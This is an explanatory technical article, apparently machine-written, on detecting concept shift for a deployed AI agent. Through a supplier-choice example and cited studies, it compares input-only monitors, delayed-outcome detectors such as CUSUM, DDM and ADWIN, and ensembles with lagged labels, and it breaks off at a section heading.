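# Detecting changed world dynamics when an AI agent's inputs look unchanged

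## What changes when the world changes but its inputs do not?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, takes an action and receives some result. Developers build agents from past experience and assume that the same action in the same situation will keep having the same effect. That assumption can fail even when everything the agent observes before acting looks the same. For example, loan applicants may resemble last year's applicants in every recorded respect but repay less often. A silent change is a change of this kind that the agent cannot learn about from any message, error or version number.

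Statisticians, causality researchers and learning-agent researchers have each worked on this problem, mostly using their own terms. A small example helps show how these terms correspond.

### An agent with two suppliers

A purchasing agent orders machine parts for a factory. It handles 20 orders a day, ten urgent and ten routine, and can send each one to supplier A or supplier B. It currently sends them all to A. A delivers 80% of urgent orders on time, perhaps because it gives rush jobs priority, and 50% of routine ones, which makes 13 orders in 20, or 65% overall. The agent has never ordered from B, which would deliver 60% of urgent orders and 40% of routine ones on time. A is better for both kinds of order, so the agent is right to send everything there.

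Twenty days after placing an order, the agent learns whether it arrived on time, so at any moment about 400 orders have no result yet.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write X for the input, here the type of order, and Y for the outcome, 1 if the parts come on time and 0 if they come late. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into factors in two ways:

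P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

P(X) is the probability of each type of order, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome for a given type. The probability that an order is urgent and arrives on time is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, classifies changes by which factor changes.

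In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the factory starts to make 15 of its 20 daily orders urgent. The overall on-time share rises to 0.725, though supplier A works exactly as before.

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. This suits problems in which the outcome produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. It doesn't suit the suppliers, because a late delivery doesn't change how urgently the factory needed the order. Urgent orders make up about 62% of on-time deliveries and 29% of late ones. If those two percentages held while the on-time share fell from 0.65 to 0.5, urgent orders would have to fall from 50% of all orders to about 45%.

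Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspaper articles that count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is, so the correct label changes even though the articles are the same.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list seven other names for label shift. Some writers use "concept shift" only when P(X) stays fixed, while Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OEBench*, use it for any change in P(Y | X). The broader definition is more useful, with "pure" added when P(X) stays fixed. Monitoring an agent's inputs alone cannot detect pure concept shift.

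### States, actions, transitions and rewards

The formula above has no place for a decision. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, adds one. The agent finds itself in a state s and takes an action a. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward rule gives the reward r, a number that scores the result. The policy π(a | s) is the rule by which the agent chooses. One step then has the distribution

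P(s, a, r, s′) = P(s) π(a | s) P(r, s′ | s, a)

The first two factors together give the policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends taking a given action in a given state. The last factor is a property of the world, and it changes when the transition rule or reward rule changes. Such a change is therefore a concept shift if we treat the pair (s, a) as the input and (r, s′) as the outcome. For the purchasing agent, the state is the order type, the action is the choice of supplier, and the reward is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one.

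In many problems the next state is also the next input, so a change in transitions can also change P(X). For example, a robot whose wheels lose their grip soon ends up in places it seldom visited before. The supplier example avoids this complication because tomorrow's orders do not depend on today's deliveries.

It matters a good deal whether the action counts as part of the input. If X is the order type alone, then what the agent's records show is an average over its own choices:

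P(Y | X) = Σₐ π(a | X) P(Y | X, a)

If the agent began to send half its urgent orders to B, the on-time share for urgent orders would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 even though both suppliers worked as before. Someone who recorded only orders and deliveries would mistake this for a change in the world. They could also miss a real change, because while every order goes to A, B's rates have zero weight in the sum and can change without affecting P(Y | X).

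### Mechanisms and interventions

Probabilities describe what goes with what. A structural causal model adds a claim about what produces what. It gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The supplier example needs three variables:

```
order type ────→ supplier
     │               │
     └──→ on time? ←─┘
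```

One simple equation for delivery counts an order as on time if a random number U between 0 and 1 is below q(order type, supplier), where q is the table of four on-time rates. That equation, with its noise U, is the mechanism for delivery, and the policy is the mechanism for the choice of supplier. An intervention overrides one mechanism by setting its variable directly, for instance by sending an order to B whatever its type, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

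Tian and Pearl (2001), in *Causal Discovery from Changes*, treat an intervention as a special case of a mechanism change. They use conditional probabilities instead of equations, and write the joint distribution as a product of factors, each giving the probability of one variable given its direct causes. A mechanism change replaces the probabilities in one factor and leaves the other factors the same. They assume that each mechanism can change without affecting the others, a property they call modularity.

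A change in the mechanism behind a variable can alter only the distributions of that variable and the variables downstream of it, so inputs upstream of the change can look the same as before. For example, order type is upstream of delivery, so a supplier can stop delivering reliably without changing the mix of orders.

A change in the world's dynamics can also leave a downstream variable's overall distribution unchanged. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that some peculiar changes do this, and they exclude them by assumption. Someone monitoring a deployed agent cannot rely on that assumption.

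Concept shift can also occur without a mechanism change. Suppose supplier A's punctuality depends on whether its warehouse is short of staff, which the agent never observes, and shortages become more frequent. The rule that determines delivery from order type, supplier and staffing stays the same, but P(Y | X) changes because X does not include staffing. The distinction hardly matters for the agent's choice tomorrow, but it matters a lot to whoever has to find and repair the fault.

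### The drop, the swap and the unused supplier

Three changes to the suppliers do not affect the stream of orders. In the drop, A's on-time rate for urgent orders falls from 0.8 to 0.5. In the swap, A's on-time rates for urgent and routine orders are exchanged, perhaps because A has moved its best crew from rush jobs to routine ones. In the unused-supplier change, A's rates stay the same and B's on-time rate for urgent orders rises from 0.6 to 0.95.

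| | A: urgent / routine | B: urgent / routine | On-time share, all orders to A | Best choice | On-time share, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.65 | Everything to A | 0.65 |
| Drop | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.50 | Urgent to B, routine to A | 0.55 |
| Swap | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.65 | Urgent to B, routine to A | 0.70 |
| Unused supplier | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.95 / 0.4 | 0.65 | Urgent to B, routine to A | 0.725 |

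In each case, the agent should send urgent orders to B. After the drop, B's 0.6 beats A's 0.5, so switching recovers one of the three on-time orders lost each day. After the swap, the agent's overall results are as good as before, but A is now the worse choice for urgent orders, and switching would gain one on-time order a day. The rise in B's urgent rate doesn't worsen the agent's results, but switching would gain one and a half on-time orders a day.

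All three changes are reward-relevant: they alter the reward a policy receives or which action is best. Many changes in the world give the agent no reason to act differently. For example, if B's urgent rate had risen only to 0.7, A would still be the better choice for everything.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proposes a measure of concept shift that can be applied to each case. The general definition pairs each old input with a nearby new one, because P(Y | X) has no definite value at inputs that never occurred. When the inputs have not changed, each input is paired with itself, and the measure is the average distance between the old and new outcome distributions at each input. For a yes-or-no outcome, that distance is the difference in probability. With order type as the input and every order going to A, the measure is 0.15 for the drop, 0.30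 for the swap and 0 for the unused-supplier change.

The swap is therefore the largest concept shift of the three, even though the overall on-time share stays the same. The change to the unused supplier is dormant, meaning it does not affect anything the agent observes under its current policy, so there is no concept shift in the agent's data.

### False alarms, power and detection delay

A monitor computes a number from incoming data and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Power is the probability of an alarm after a change, and it is always defined for a particular change and amount of data. Detection delay is the time, or number of observations, between the change and the alarm.

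A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but lowers power and lengthens delay. Figures for power or delay therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that runs every day needs a very low rate, because even a 1% daily chance of a false alarm gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 uneventful days, if the days are independent.

Outcome delay is the time between an action and when its outcome arrives, which is 20 days for the purchasing agent. Any monitor that relies on outcomes has a detection delay at least as long as the outcome delay.

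### How common concept shift is in real data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on census and traffic tables, mostly from one state or city, and tested them on data from another. They compared the old and new relationships between inputs and outcomes on inputs common to both datasets, and attributed the accuracy loss found there to a change in P(Y | X). Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target data. In 87.2% of these pairs, the change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%).

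In one case from Liu and colleagues, a model that predicts income lost 10.3 points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from a change in P(Y | X). When they added a single census variable, on how well a person speaks English, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. Much of the apparent change in how the inputs relate to income was a change in a cause missing from those inputs. They suspect that missing variables explain most shifts of this kind in tabular data, and that images and text are less affected because the input already contains most of what determines the label. By that reasoning, a purchasing agent is close to the tabular case even if its orders arrive as text, because an order form doesn't describe the state of the supplier's warehouse.

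Nearly all of those comparisons are between places, though, while a deployed agent mostly stays in one place as time passes. In the one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, which uses census data on health coverage from 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, but changes in P(Y | X) accounted for only 13% of that drop. This is a single case, but it is reason enough not to apply the 87.2% figure to deployed agents.

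In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) provide better evidence on change over time. They studied 242 medical outcomes from 2015 to 2020, for a total of 1,010 combinations of outcome and year. For each combination, they fitted one model to the previous year's data and another to the current year's, then tested whether the newer model did better on current patients. It did in 98 cases (9.7%), 62 of them in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. When they searched for affected subgroups, they found at least one in 93.0% of cases. This count is generous because the search selects patients on whom the old model does worse and may use the outcome itself to do so. Both percentages combine all types of shift.

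Diao and colleagues also lump them together. They ran drift detectors on 55 real data streams, covering subjects such as power consumption and sales. In 80% of the streams, the detectors reported drift in more than a tenth of the time windows. No one knows how many changes those streams really contain, so some of the reports may be false alarms.

The answer also depends on what one measures. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for measured differences between participants, such as age and education, did not account for the differences in results, so P(Y | X) must have varied between sites. On a standardised scale, however, the shift in P(Y | X) was often smaller than the shift in P(X). This need not contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured lost accuracy, because a small shift in P(Y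 | X) can reduce a model's accuracy more than a large shift in P(X). The replication teams also tried hard to keep everything the same, and an agent's environment is not controlled in this way.

The shift can be large when nobody holds conditions steady. Chen and Xia applied their measure to a public contest in which thousands of entrants tried to predict the heat stability of enzymes from families absent from the training data. They attribute the entrants' general failure to large differences in P(Y | X) between enzyme families, so this too is a comparison across groups rather than over time.

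The insurance data contains the closest real counterpart to the supplier example. In 2019 the share of patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure, it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues link this to a decision by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to stop paying for such consultations. Heart failure is more common among Medicare patients, so the rate fell further in that group. Even if a patient's illness had not changed since the year before, the same medical record would now lead to a different result.

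## Can a monitor that sees only inputs detect the change?

A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, however large the shift or however much data it collects. Some of these monitors work well when the inputs change. Researchers have built many of them because inputs are available at once, so a monitor that needed nothing else could raise an alarm within days of a change. Outcomes can take weeks or years. The purchasing agent waits 20 days for each outcome, and Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

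### Why power equals the false-alarm rate

A monitor starts with some material from before the change, such as old orders, their outcomes and a trained model. Call this material D. The monitor then receives n new inputs and computes a number from them:

T = t(D, X₁, …, Xₙ)

The monitor raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c. The function t can be anything from a simple count to a neural network. It may also use random numbers, as long as they don't depend on the new outcomes.

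In a pure concept shift P(X) stays the same, so if the inputs are independent of one another, X₁, …, Xₙ have the same joint distribution whether or not the shift has happened. Applying the same function to quantities with the same distribution gives results with the same distribution. Therefore

P(T > c after the shift) = P(T > c with no shift)

The left side is the monitor's power and the right side is its false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold changes both by the same amount, and more data does not make them differ.

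For example, suppose each order is equally likely to be urgent or routine, and a monitor raises an alarm when the last 100 orders include at most 40 or at least 60 urgent ones. With no change in the world, this happens 5.7% of the time. The alarm is just as likely after supplier A's on-time rate for urgent orders drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and would be even if A stopped delivering altogether.

Detection delay, the time from the shift to the next alarm, has the same distribution as the wait for a false alarm. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day, it will take 100 days on average to raise an alarm after the shift, and the shift will not have caused that alarm.

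The proof works only if the distribution of the whole input sequence stays the same, which is a stronger condition than the distribution of each individual input staying the same. This condition fails for the robot whose wheels lose their grip, because its later inputs change too, but it holds for the purchasing agent.

A slight shift in the inputs would barely help an input-only monitor in practice. Suppose the share of urgent orders rose from 50% to 51% when the drop occurred. No rule using one day's 20 orders could have power more than about 3.5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 19,600 orders, or 980 days, to reach 80% power.

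### Predictions, confidence scores and attributions

Many monitors track a model's predictions, its confidence (the probability it gives to its top answer) or its feature attributions (how much each input contributed to a prediction) instead of its raw inputs. If the model is fixed, all of these are functions of X, so the proof covers them too. It doesn't cover a model that keeps learning from new outcomes, but a monitor that reads that model's outputs is using outcomes indirectly.

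Solozobov ran four such monitors on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018, using a simple model trained on the 2008 loans. The monitors tracked the applicants' features and the model's scores, prediction uncertainty and confidence distribution. To create a pure concept shift, Solozobov switched the recorded outcome (default or repayment) for 3% to 25% of the loans, depending on the year. In every year, all four readings were identical with and without the switch.

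That result was guaranteed, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software. Even without switched outcomes, all four monitors were over their alarm thresholds in every year from 2012, because borrowers had changed so much since 2008. Someone who looked only at the data with switched outcomes would have seen four alarms and might have wrongly concluded that the monitors had detected the switch.

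Feature attributions can seem to be an exception. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) constructs a case with two inputs that have the same distribution. The outcome is X₁²X₂ plus noise before the change and X₁X₂² plus noise afterwards, so the inputs swap roles. With 50,000 samples from each period, a standard test found a difference in the attributions but not in the inputs, outcomes or predictions.

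However, the attributions came from two models, and the second had been trained on outcomes from after the change. If Mougan Navarro had applied the first model to the new inputs, its attributions would have had the same distribution as before. Mougan Navarro accepts this and states that attributions cannot reveal concept shift without new labels. The example does show that attributions can help once outcomes arrive. The change in the example, like the swap of A's on-time rates for urgent and routine orders, leaves the overall distribution of outcomes the same, so a monitor of the average outcome would not detect it.

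### Monitors based on disagreement

A more elaborate approach, *STUDD* (2022) by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, trains a student model to reproduce the predictions of the deployed model, the teacher. It then tracks how often the two disagree on new inputs. The student learned to copy the teacher only on familiar inputs, so a rise in disagreement suggests that the inputs have changed.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a disagreement monitor for prior-fitted networks. These networks are trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples as a prompt, they predict the labels of new rows without further training. CALD needs a small set of labelled rows from before deployment, called the anchor set, and a batch of new rows without labels.

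CALD retrains the model's final part, the decoder, for 50 short steps to keep predicting the anchor labels correctly while making its predictions on the new batch differ from its original ones. These aims conflict if the new rows resemble the old ones, because changing the predictions on the new rows also worsens those on the anchor set. When the new rows are unlike the old ones, the aims interfere less and the anchor error ends up lower. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is in the lowest 5% of values from trial runs on unshifted batches.

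CALD works well on the shifts it was designed for. In seven of the 14 datasets, the shifts lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 points. On six of those seven, the better of two versions of CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches, and on the seventh it detected 71%.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested it on pure concept shift. They left the inputs of each test batch alone and permuted the labels, so that every row of one class now counted as another. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a shifted batch looks more suspicious to the monitor than an unshifted one, with 0.5 for pure chance. On nine of ten datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. For comparison, they also changed the proportions of the classes, which usually changes the inputs too. Four of the ten datasets show the pattern and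 its exceptions:

| Dataset | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, class proportions changed | AUROC, labels permuted | Accuracy change, labels permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98.2 points |
| Adult Income (census) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −64.9 points |
| Covertype (forest plots) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87.2 points |
| UCI Heart (patients) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −52.2 points |

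Nguyen and colleagues trace Covertype's 0.79 to their sampling, which selected rows by class and so slightly altered the inputs when the labels changed. UCI Heart scores 0.87 after the shift, but it also scores 0.88 with no shift, because of a quirk in how the data was split. The experiment used only two random seeds, which matters little for the main result because the proof already guarantees it. The two odd datasets show how easily an experiment can wrongly suggest that a monitor detects concept shift.

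The changes in class proportions barely affected accuracy, yet CALD detected them strongly on seven of the ten datasets. So it raised alarms for nearly harmless changes and missed disastrous ones. Nguyen and colleagues explain the mismatch with a formula for the loss of accuracy:

accuracy loss = E_old[(r − 1) × error], where r = P_new(x, y) / P_old(x, y)

E_old is an average over the old data, and "error" is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Only changes in how often the model's mistakes occur contribute to the loss. Suppose a model predicts "on time" for every order sent to A. The share of all orders that are urgent and late rises from 10% before the drop to 25% after it, so r is 2.5 for these orders and the loss is (2.5 − 1) × 0.10 = 0.15. In a pure concept shift, P(x) cancels out of r, leaving P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x), and new inputs carry no information about that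 ratio.

### When the inputs move as well

Builders of label-free monitors mostly accept this limit. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, write that without labels they can detect only a change in the inputs, either alone or together with a change in P(Y | X). Cerqueira and colleagues likewise expect their student and teacher models to diverge only if the change affects the inputs.

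*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten detectors that use no labels and tests seven of them on eleven real data streams. Solozobov cites it as confirming that such detectors miss a change in P(Y | X) unless the inputs shift too.

A monitor that sees only inputs can be useful because inputs and dynamics could often shift together. Whatever disrupts a supplier may also disrupt its customers. Suppose a transport strike makes supplier A's urgent deliveries late and also leaves the factory short of parts, so that on average 15 of its 20 daily orders become urgent. A monitor that raises an alarm on any day with 15 or more urgent orders would raise a false alarm on about 2% of normal days. Once the strike begins, it has about a 62% chance of raising an alarm each day, so it will probably raise one within two days.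 A monitor that relies on outcomes would have to wait at least 20 days.

The monitor would raise the same alarm if the factory were just busy and A were delivering as reliably as ever. The alarm is therefore a good reason to check on A, for example by telephone, but not to switch to another supplier.

### What performance estimates have to assume

Without new outcomes, some methods estimate how accurate a model still is. Mougan Navarro notes that nobody can do this reliably for shifted data without making assumptions about the shift.

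The usual assumption is that any shift is a covariate shift and that the old data includes every kind of input that now occurs. The estimate is an average of old results, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in the new data. When three quarters of orders become urgent and A works as before, this method gives the correct on-time share, 0.725. After the drop, with half the orders urgent as usual, it gives 0.65, but the true share is 0.50.

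Confidence-based estimates instead assume that the model is still calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. Average confidence then equals average accuracy. A model that gives A's urgent orders an 80% chance of being on time and its routine orders 50% has an average confidence of 0.65 in on-time delivery. This average stays the same after the drop, so the estimate is off by 0.15, which is exactly the amount by which calibration has failed.

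Confidence can still help distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from mostly harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of CALD that raises an alarm only if average confidence on the new batch has also fallen far enough. On shifts that did little harm, the share of batches with no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But the added condition can only cancel alarms, so it doesn't help detect concept shift, and they warn that it would cancel real alarms if the model were overconfident.

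Both kinds of estimate rely on an assumption about P(Y | X) after the change, and new inputs alone cannot test that assumption. The estimates are therefore least trustworthy when P(Y | X) changes unexpectedly, which is also when an operator most needs them.

### Adding the missing input

Another response is to change what counts as an input, because a concept shift may come from a cause that X leaves out, such as staffing at A's warehouse. If z is that cause, then

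P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(z | X) P(Y | X, z)

If P(z | X) changes while P(Y | X, z) stays the same, someone who records only X sees a concept shift. If they also record z, they see a covariate shift, which an input monitor can detect.

Suppose the drop happens because A's warehouse runs short of staff. On fully staffed days A gives urgent orders priority and delivers 90% of them on time. On short-staffed days it treats them like any other order and delivers 50% on time. It delivers 50% of routine orders on time on both kinds of day. At first one day in four is short-staffed, which gives urgent orders an on-time rate of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Then every day becomes short-staffed, and the rate falls to 0.5, though the stream of orders looks the same throughout.

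If A now shares a daily staffing report, the monitor can raise an alarm after five short-staffed days in a row. Before the change, any given five-day period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, assuming staffing on each day is independent of the next. After the change, the alarm comes by the fifth day, at least 15 days before an outcome-based monitor could react. Real shortages tend to last several days, so a practical rule would need more than five short-staffed days in a row.

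The agent can also use the report to correct its performance estimate. If past records show A's on-time rate for each combination of order type and staffing, the agent can calculate that the overall on-time share is now 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 before any of the affected outcomes arrive.

The sensor helps only with the cause it measures. If A's managers stopped giving urgent orders priority, the on-time rate for those orders would also fall from 0.8 to 0.5, but the staffing report would look normal. P(Y | X, z) itself would have changed, so the proof would apply again with order type and staffing together as the input. A record of A's priority rules would reveal this change, but someone would have to think of collecting it beforehand. Liu and colleagues already had outcomes from both California and Puerto Rico to guide them when they added the question about spoken English to their income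 model.

Past records must also cover the new conditions. If A had never been short of staff before, the first report of a shortage would stand out, but the agent would have no on-time rate for short-staffed days, so it couldn't tell from its records whether the shortage mattered.

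## How soon can delayed outcomes reveal the change?

When supplier A's on-time rate for urgent orders drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent's records show nothing unusual for 20 days. After that, results for ten affected orders arrive each day, and a good monitor can raise an alarm after three or four days of results. Most of the detection delay comes from waiting for outcomes, so getting them sooner helps far more than improving the statistics.

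### Adding up the evidence

One late delivery means little, because A delivered one urgent order in five late even before the drop. A monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence, and the standard way to do so is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Write p₀(y) for the probability of outcome y before the change and p₁(y) for its probability afterwards. The sum starts at g₀ = 0, and each new outcome yₜ updates it:

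gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ)])

The monitor raises an alarm when gₜ reaches a threshold h. The logarithm is positive for outcomes that the change makes more likely and negative for outcomes that it makes less likely. For urgent orders, a late delivery adds ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 and an on-time delivery subtracts 0.47. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long run of on-time deliveries can't push it so low that it hides a later change.

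The first step is about twice the size of the second, so a clerk could do nearly as well with whole numbers. The clerk would keep a running sum, adding 2 for each late urgent order and subtracting 1 for each on-time one, never letting it go below zero, and would raise an alarm when it reaches 16. While A works as before, the sum tends to fall, and it reaches 16 by chance about once in 10,000 urgent orders, or 1,000 days. After the drop, the sum rises by 0.5 per urgent order on average, so it takes about 30 urgent orders to go from zero to 16.

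These figures assume that deliveries are independent. If a storm delays all ten of a day's urgent orders, the sum jumps by 20 and the alarm sounds, though A may be back to normal the next day.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) cites proofs from 1971 and 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest or nearly the shortest average delay for a given average time between false alarms. The proofs assume the monitor knows p₀ and p₁. The agent can estimate p₀ from its records, but it has to guess p₁. Evans and G'Sell handle this by averaging the evidence over a range of guesses.

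### The shortest possible delay

The average amount that each outcome adds after the change, ignoring the floor at zero, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new outcome distribution from the old:

D = Σ_y p₁(y) ln[p₁(y) / p₀(y)]

D is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as outcomes that used to be rare become common. For the drop, D = 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223.

If a monitor averages γ observations between false alarms, its detection delay is at least about

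ln(γ) / D

observations in the worst case. Gary Lorden, a mathematician, proved this in 1971 for large γ and showed that CUSUM achieves it. With 10,000 urgent orders between false alarms, the formula gives 9.21 / 0.223, or about 41 urgent orders, which is four days' worth. Adding the 20-day wait makes 24 days. The drop causes three extra late orders a day, so about 72 orders arrive late before the agent can react.

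The whole-number rule needed only 30 orders because the formula omits constants that still matter when γ is 10,000. The difference is about one day, or three late orders. The agent places 60 of the 72 extra late orders before the first affected outcome arrives, so no choice of detector can prevent those.

The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about ten urgent orders, or one day. Small changes take much longer to detect. If A's urgent rate fell only to 0.7, D would be 0.028 and the formula would give about 330 urgent orders, or 33 days, before adding the outcome delay.

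Detection also depends on which outcomes go into the sum. For a monitor that tracks only the overall on-time share, which falls from 0.65 to 0.50, the divergence is just 0.047 per order. With the same 1,000 days between false alarms, it needs about 210 orders of both kinds to detect the change, which takes more than ten days. It would miss the swap, because the swap leaves the overall share unchanged. Keeping a separate sum for each order type doubles the chances of a false alarm, but allowing for this adds only about three urgent orders to the delay.

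### DDM and ADWIN

Many detectors for machine-learning models look for a rise in the error rate without guessing what the new rate will be. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate pᵢ over all i predictions so far and its standard error sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ exceeds p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when that sum exceeds p_min + 3s_min.

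Suppose a model predicts that every urgent order will be on time, so each late order counts as an error. If the drop comes after 1,000 urgent orders and the counts match their expected values, DDM needs about 90 more urgent orders to raise an alarm. If the drop comes after 10,000, DDM needs about 270 more, because it averages the new errors with a longer run of mostly correct predictions.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", forgets old data when they stop matching the new. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries cutting it into an older and a newer part at many points. In its original form, it raises an alarm and discards older data when the two error rates differ by more than

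√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets how readily the detector raises an alarm. With δ = 0.002, a common setting, ADWIN needs about 90 urgent orders to detect the drop after a history of 1,000, and about 95 after 10,000. It is slower than the CUSUM rule, but it doesn't require either rate as an input, and a long history hardly slows it. The comparison is rough because the three detectors have different false-alarm rates.

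### While the outcomes are on their way

Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked which changes a monitor can detect before the labels arrive. The answer depends on whether the inputs change, whether the outcome's distribution given the input changes, and whether the two changes are related. The supplier example has a case of each combination:

| Inputs change? | Outcomes given inputs change? | Example | During the 20-day wait |
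|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A transport strike delays A and makes more orders urgent | An input monitor can raise an alarm |
| Yes | No | The factory is busier, and A works as before | An input monitor can raise the same alarm |
| No | Yes | The drop | An input monitor can raise only false alarms |
| No | No | Nothing changes | An input monitor can raise only false alarms |

In *Advanced Issues in Stream Classification*, Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013) call the case of the busy factory a false positive and the case of the drop a false negative.

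*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of how much late labels delay detection. The experiments used seven kinds of synthetic stream, each with 100,000 observations and four changes, and every label arrived 10,000 observations late. On MIXED, a stream with abrupt changes, the median detection delay was 10,032 observations for ADWIN and 10,010.5 for HDDM_W, a detector that gives recent errors more weight. Both raised four alarms in the typical run, one for each change. Waiting for labels accounted for 10,000 observations of each delay, so once labels from after the change began to arrive, ADWIN needed only 32 more observations to detect it and HDDM_W only 10.5.

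Some detectors in the same experiment appear far quicker only because of false alarms. One based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares recent errors with earlier ones, had a median delay of 0.04 observations, although no label from after a change was available until 10,000 observations later. It raised about 2,400 alarms in a typical run, so one nearly always came just after a change. Any average delay shorter than the label delay is a sign of false alarms.

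Alencar and colleagues also found that late labels lowered the model's accuracy on another stream with four abrupt changes, from 81.12% with immediate labels to 66.33%. Slow detection explains only part of this drop, because the model also learned from the late labels.

Missing labels, unlike late ones, reduce the evidence available for detecting a change. ADWIN typically found all four abrupt changes on five of the seven streams when every label arrived 10,000 observations late, but on only two when 99% of labels were missing and the rest arrived on time. According to the formula for detection delay, if the purchasing agent learned the results of a random tenth of its orders, it would need 410 urgent orders instead of 41 to collect the same evidence, which would take 41 days instead of four. If it learned no results, it would collect no evidence.

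The delay may also depend on the outcome. Suppose A confirmed each on-time delivery on day 10, but the agent could record an order as late only on day 20. If a monitor used every result as soon as it arrived, the newest orders in its data would all be on time, even after the drop. Waiting until each order is 20 days old before counting it removes this bias, but counting confirmations on day 10 is better. The share of urgent orders confirmed by then would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so the agent could detect the drop ten days sooner and avoid about 30 late orders.

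### Combining late outcomes with current inputs

*Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (Xu and Klabjan, 2020) combines six signals. One is a moving average of the model's error rate, computed from the latest labels to arrive. Another tracks how strongly those labels would push the model to change its parameters. The other four need no labels. One of them measures the model's uncertainty, and three measure how far new inputs differ from the training data. The system raises an alarm if the error-rate signal does, or if at least three of the other five do.

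In a pure concept shift, the four label-free signals raise only false alarms. The parameter signal can't reach three votes alone, so in practice detection depends on the error rate, which arrives late. Two of Xu and Klabjan's simulated streams, Sea and Sine2, are close to this case, because the rule that assigns the labels changes while the input distribution stays the same. On Sea, the ensemble took 17.7 batches on average to detect a change and ADWIN took 18.0. On Sine2, the ensemble took 10.4 and DDM took 9.3, but the ensemble missed two of the nine changes and DDM missed five. The ensemble's advantage there was that it missed fewer changes and raised fewer false alarms, with little if any gain in speed.

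The ensemble did better when the inputs changed too. In one test, images from a second collection of handwritten digits entered the stream abruptly, with a new digit every 100 batches. The ensemble missed one of nine changes, while DDM missed seven. When the average label delay rose from two batches to ten, the ensemble's detection delay rose only from 24.0 to 28.6 batches, presumably because the label-free signals provided evidence before the labels arrived.

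### Buying outcomes

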